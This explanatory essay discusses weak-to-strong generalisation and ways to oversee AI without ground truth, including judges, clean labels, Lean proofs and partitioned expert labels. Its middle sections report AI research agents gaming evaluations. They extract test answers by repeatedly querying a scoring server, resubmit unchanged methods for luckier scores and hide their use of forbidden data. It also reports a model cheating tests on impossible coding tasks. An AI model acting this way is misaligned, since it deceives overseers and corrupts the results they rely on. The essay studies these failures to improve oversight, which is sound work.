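The study used a Qwen teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chat responses was better. Wen and colleagues tuned four earlier methods by hand and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Their nine AI agents then reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

The researchers describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Most of them look for signs inside the student that a label is wrong. The method that scored 0.93 works roughly like this:

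1. Search the student's internal activations for a pattern that separates better responses from worse ones, without using any labels.
2. Train the student mainly on examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher.
3. Adjust the student so that its verdicts are confident and don't depend on which response comes first.
4. Repeat this 16 times and combine the resulting students.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the student's own prediction using Bayes' rule, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. Like the confidence loss, it lets the student's prediction override a doubtful label.

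The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but worked less well on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, because it relied on the untrained student's verdicts, which were much worse there.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, showed no clear gain. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the research page it was the Bayesian method, which had scored 0.78. The team tried only that method, and had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. The trial suggests that such methods may not transfer, but it is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

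### Answers that leak through a score

The agents never saw the correct answers to the test, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. That was enough for them to work out some of the answers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. Changing one prediction from wrong to right raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005. An agent can therefore learn the answer to a question by changing its prediction and checking whether the score goes up or down. In the study, agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

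The agents found other shortcuts. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. An overseer would normally welcome such tests, but here they defeated the purpose of the experiment, which used code to stand in for work that nobody can check.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that used them, but the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder questions meant to test whether a method generalised. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

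Unlimited scoring can inflate a result even if nobody cheats. If 100 methods would all score 70% in the long run and their scores vary independently, the luckiest will get about 73.6% on a test of 1,000 questions. With the same teacher and ceiling as before, its PGR will appear to be 0.68 when it is really 0.50. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The result of 0.94 on mathematics is some reassurance that the best method was not just lucky, although the team allowed the method's settings to be retuned for the new data.

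In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to reduce ten failings, such as deception and flattering users. As extra precautions, a monitor read the agents' code, and the agents never saw any test questions. The agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failing.

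Even so, the researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden data. The team kept one benchmark secret from the agents but used it to choose which method to test further, so the final test was a separate behavioural audit. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

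### Decisions that depend on the answers

Human researchers use correct answers in similar ways, usually quite openly. Burns and colleagues note that they checked their students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process throughout the project. Elsewhere, the answers have guided several other decisions:

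| Decision | How the answers helped | What an overseer without them could do |
|---|---|---|
| Which method to use | Researchers compared scores and kept the best | Choose in advance, or test on easier tasks |
| When to stop training | The mathematics chains used each student's peak | Stop when the student best matches the weak labels |
| Which labels to keep | The trust functions in chess learned from solved puzzles | Train the filter on easier questions |
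| Which model teaches next | The mathematics chains used the best version of each student | Use the final version |
| How often to expect a "yes" | The confidence loss assumed about half the answers were "yes" | Guess the proportion |

The effect of these decisions varies. On reward modeling, where PGR was usually about 0.1, Burns and colleagues raised it by 0.1 to 0.2 by also training the student on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings. Stopping training at the best point, which requires the correct answers, typically added only about 0.05, less than on the language tasks.

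A few correct answers might be enough for some of these decisions. Two theoretical results suggest roughly how many an overseer would need, one for choosing teachers and the other for measuring a model's accuracy.

### Choosing a teacher

The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one, because a student copies some of its teacher's mistakes but not others. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) ask whether an overseer could tell which teacher to use from unlabelled questions alone.

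Usually it couldn't. In one of their examples, two teachers give exactly the same outputs in two imaginary worlds, and only the correct answers differ. The table shows the average squared errors that follow from their example:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of A | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher B | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of B | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In World 1, the overseer should use teacher A directly, because training a student on A's labels increases the error. In World 2, A's student improves on A, but B is the better teacher. Everything the overseer can observe is the same in both worlds, so it can't tell which one it is in, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

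An overseer can sometimes compare students using only unlabelled data if it knows exactly how each teacher learned, including the teacher's features and the formula used to fit them. The teachers' outputs then reveal the correct function except in directions that none of the teachers could detect. If every student's output has the same component in those directions, the overseer can still rank the students. If that component is zero, the overseer can also tell whether each student is better than its teacher. Nobody has such an exact description of how a person or a large language model learned.

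Without that knowledge, the overseer needs clean labels, which are correct answers to a random sample of questions. Li and Cai prove that the expected extra error from choosing an imperfect mixture of teachers can be kept to:

extra error ≤ V × d / n

Here n is the number of clean labels, and d measures how many independent differences between the students remain unresolved, which is at most one less than the number of teachers. V is an upper limit on the average squared difference between the clean labels and what the overseer could already predict. With five teachers, d is at most 4. If V is 1, then 400 clean labels bring the expected extra error down to 0.01.

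This is fairly encouraging, because 400 is small and doesn't grow with the size of the student. But the theory covers only students whose output depends linearly on their labels, and the experiments use synthetic data. The sample must also include the kinds of question that matter. If it misses a rare kind, the error on those questions can be large. People are also least able to supply correct answers to the questions that are hardest for a superhuman system.

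### Measuring a model that is as good as its judge

To measure a model's accuracy, a developer might have a person check a few answers and an AI judge grade the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that this saves surprisingly little human checking when the judge is no better than the model it grades.

An uncorrected judge can even rank models backwards. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks both models against its own answers, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. The better model scores lower because it disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes. In a real test, Llama 3 70B was right on about 79% of the questions but ranked ten leading models far out of their correct order.

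The standard remedy is to measure the judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it:

1. The judge marks a very large set of answers and approves 80% of them.
2. People check a small sample. The judge approves 78% of it, but only 70% of the answers are right.
3. The judge is 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 72%.

This gives an unbiased estimate, but the small sample limits its precision. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the judge can reduce the number of correct answers needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half, and the factor therefore at most two, when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. In that case, a developer who needs 1,000 correct answers without a judge still needs at least 500 with unlimited verdicts.

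High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee even that saving. Here are three invented judges of a model that is right 90% of the time. Each judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time:

| The judge's mistakes | Correct answers needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 1,000 |
| Wrongly approves and wrongly rejects equally often | About 800 |
| Only rejects right answers | About 560 |

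The judge that approves everything is useless, even though it agrees with the truth as often as the others. A judge that shares the model's errors becomes more like this one, because it tends to approve the model's mistakes.

In tests with real models, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts, the saving rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not for stronger models.

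These limits apply when judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the factor could be as high as 20, so the result strengthens the case for making checks easier. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of false approval and false rejection into the estimate. But an overseer still needs evidence about those rates, and for superhuman work it may have nothing to measure them with.

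### How superhuman students may differ

Even with enough correct answers, the small models in these experiments might not represent superhuman ones well. Burns and colleagues name two differences that could make their results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists imitation saliency among the ways its experiments differ from supervising a superhuman model. A superhuman model will probably find human mistakes much easier to copy than today's students find the mistakes of small models. Suppose a doctor who labels treatment plans always overlooks the same rare drug interaction. A superhuman student might know both that the interaction is dangerous and that doctors overlook it. Training on the doctor's labels would reward the student for copying the oversight.

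The other difference is pretraining leakage. A student that learns to answer simple science questions from weak labels has almost certainly read similar questions and answers during pretraining, so the labels only need to bring out something it has already seen people do. A model could acquire superhuman skills by trial and error instead. Those skills may not appear in any text, and they may be harder to bring out. The experiment with AlexNet and image models suggests that weak labels can also bring out knowledge a model has never seen people demonstrate, but recognising pictures is well within human ability.

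Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models. That would test whether models copy human mistakes more readily than the mistakes of other models. It would not solve the problem of leakage, since the models have read plenty of text by adults.

### Why failures are still informative

These differences make the experiments easier than the real problem, so we can learn more from failures than from successes. If a method can't overcome a weak teacher's mistakes when they are hard to copy and the student has already read good answers, it will probably struggle without those advantages. Burns and colleagues reason this way when they take the low PGR for reward models to suggest that ordinary training on human ratings will work poorly for superhuman systems.

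An important exception to this argument is that some methods fail only because the models are too small. Wen and colleagues found that methods using reinforcement learning or examples in a prompt mostly failed on their small models, but they think these methods might work on more capable ones. The confidence loss slightly hurt small students but helped the largest ones a lot. A single failure therefore isn't enough to reject a method. A failure that gets worse as the student grows, as happened with direct teaching in the first chess experiment, is much stronger evidence against it.

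Success on tasks with known answers doesn't by itself show that a method will work on tasks nobody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues point out that overseers would have to predict performance on those tasks because they couldn't measure it directly. The alternative is to find more tasks where ground truth is available even when people can't produce the answer themselves.

### Proofs that a computer can check

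Mathematics has a source of ground truth that doesn't depend on the ability of the person checking. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), by the chief architect of the proof checker Lean, explains that Lean relies on a small trusted core and that other programs can check its proofs independently. The core only confirms that each step follows the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a student or a superhuman system found the proof, or whether anyone understands how. Unlike the weak judges in other experiments, Lean doesn't become less reliable as the system it checks becomes more capable.

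That removes what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally check every result they rely on. It has also let AI mathematics advance very quickly in 2026. By August, OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade, and had published Lean versions of the proofs.

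Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had tried without success. This omission affects only the estimate of how capable the model is, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it. The omission would be serious in an experiment that reports the best of many noisy scores.

The same method works for software if someone can specify exactly what a program should do. De Moura (2026, *Lean*) reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone chose, and a model may try to cheat them. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks.

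The hard part is stating what the program should do. Lean can verify that a compressed file always unpacks to the original, but not that the user wanted the file compressed. If the formal statement is wrong, a proof of it can be valid even though the program doesn't do what the user wanted.

Many important questions have no formal statement. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria for a good answer are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. The difficult cases are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and it took new experiments and a new theory to change their minds.

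Safety research includes many judgements of this kind. A proof checker could confirm that certain assumptions imply a model is safe, but somebody would still have to judge whether those assumptions are true of the real model. Perfect checking also doesn't guarantee endless improvement. In the EvoCoT experiments, the performance of models trained on their own reasoning levelled off even though the researchers knew all the correct answers.

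### Experts who can rule answers out

People can also combine their knowledge to check an answer that none of them could give alone. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* turns these partial judgements into a measure of accuracy:

1. Take a multiple-choice question and pick one of its options at random.
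2. Ask the specialist in that option whether it is the right answer.
3. If the specialist says no, record the option as ruled out.
4. Count how often the AI's answers avoid the options that specialists ruled out.

Avoiding one wrong option is easy, so the raw count is too generous. If each question has K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out option a fraction q of the time, its accuracy is:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

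With four options and q at 0.9, the AI's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The AI is wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option that the specialist ruled out, so the AI picks the ruled-out option in 10% of cases.

The method needs more labels that each rule out one option than it would need correct answers. For an AI that is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, about 3.9 ruled-out options are as informative as one correct answer. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the number rises to 71.

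The experiments fit this pattern. When an AI sorted medical abstracts by disease, ruled-out options gave an accuracy estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, ruled-out options gave 10.8% and ordinary labels gave 19.4%. The 10.8% estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which makes it almost useless. Combining the two kinds of label usually gave a more precise estimate than either alone.

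An automatic search also used the labels to find better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. But the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, so the answers may have influenced a choice here too.

The researchers simulated the specialists in these experiments by generating labels from known answers, so the labels contained no mistakes. Real specialists would sometimes make mistakes, especially where their fields overlap, and could share the same blind spots.

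The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer, with a specialist for each. Problems outside examinations can meet this requirement. When a large online service fails, the engineers for each component can check whether it caused the failure, even if nobody understands the whole service. But a superhuman system might suggest a cause that isn't on the list. Every engineer could then correctly rule out their own component and still not know whether the system was right.
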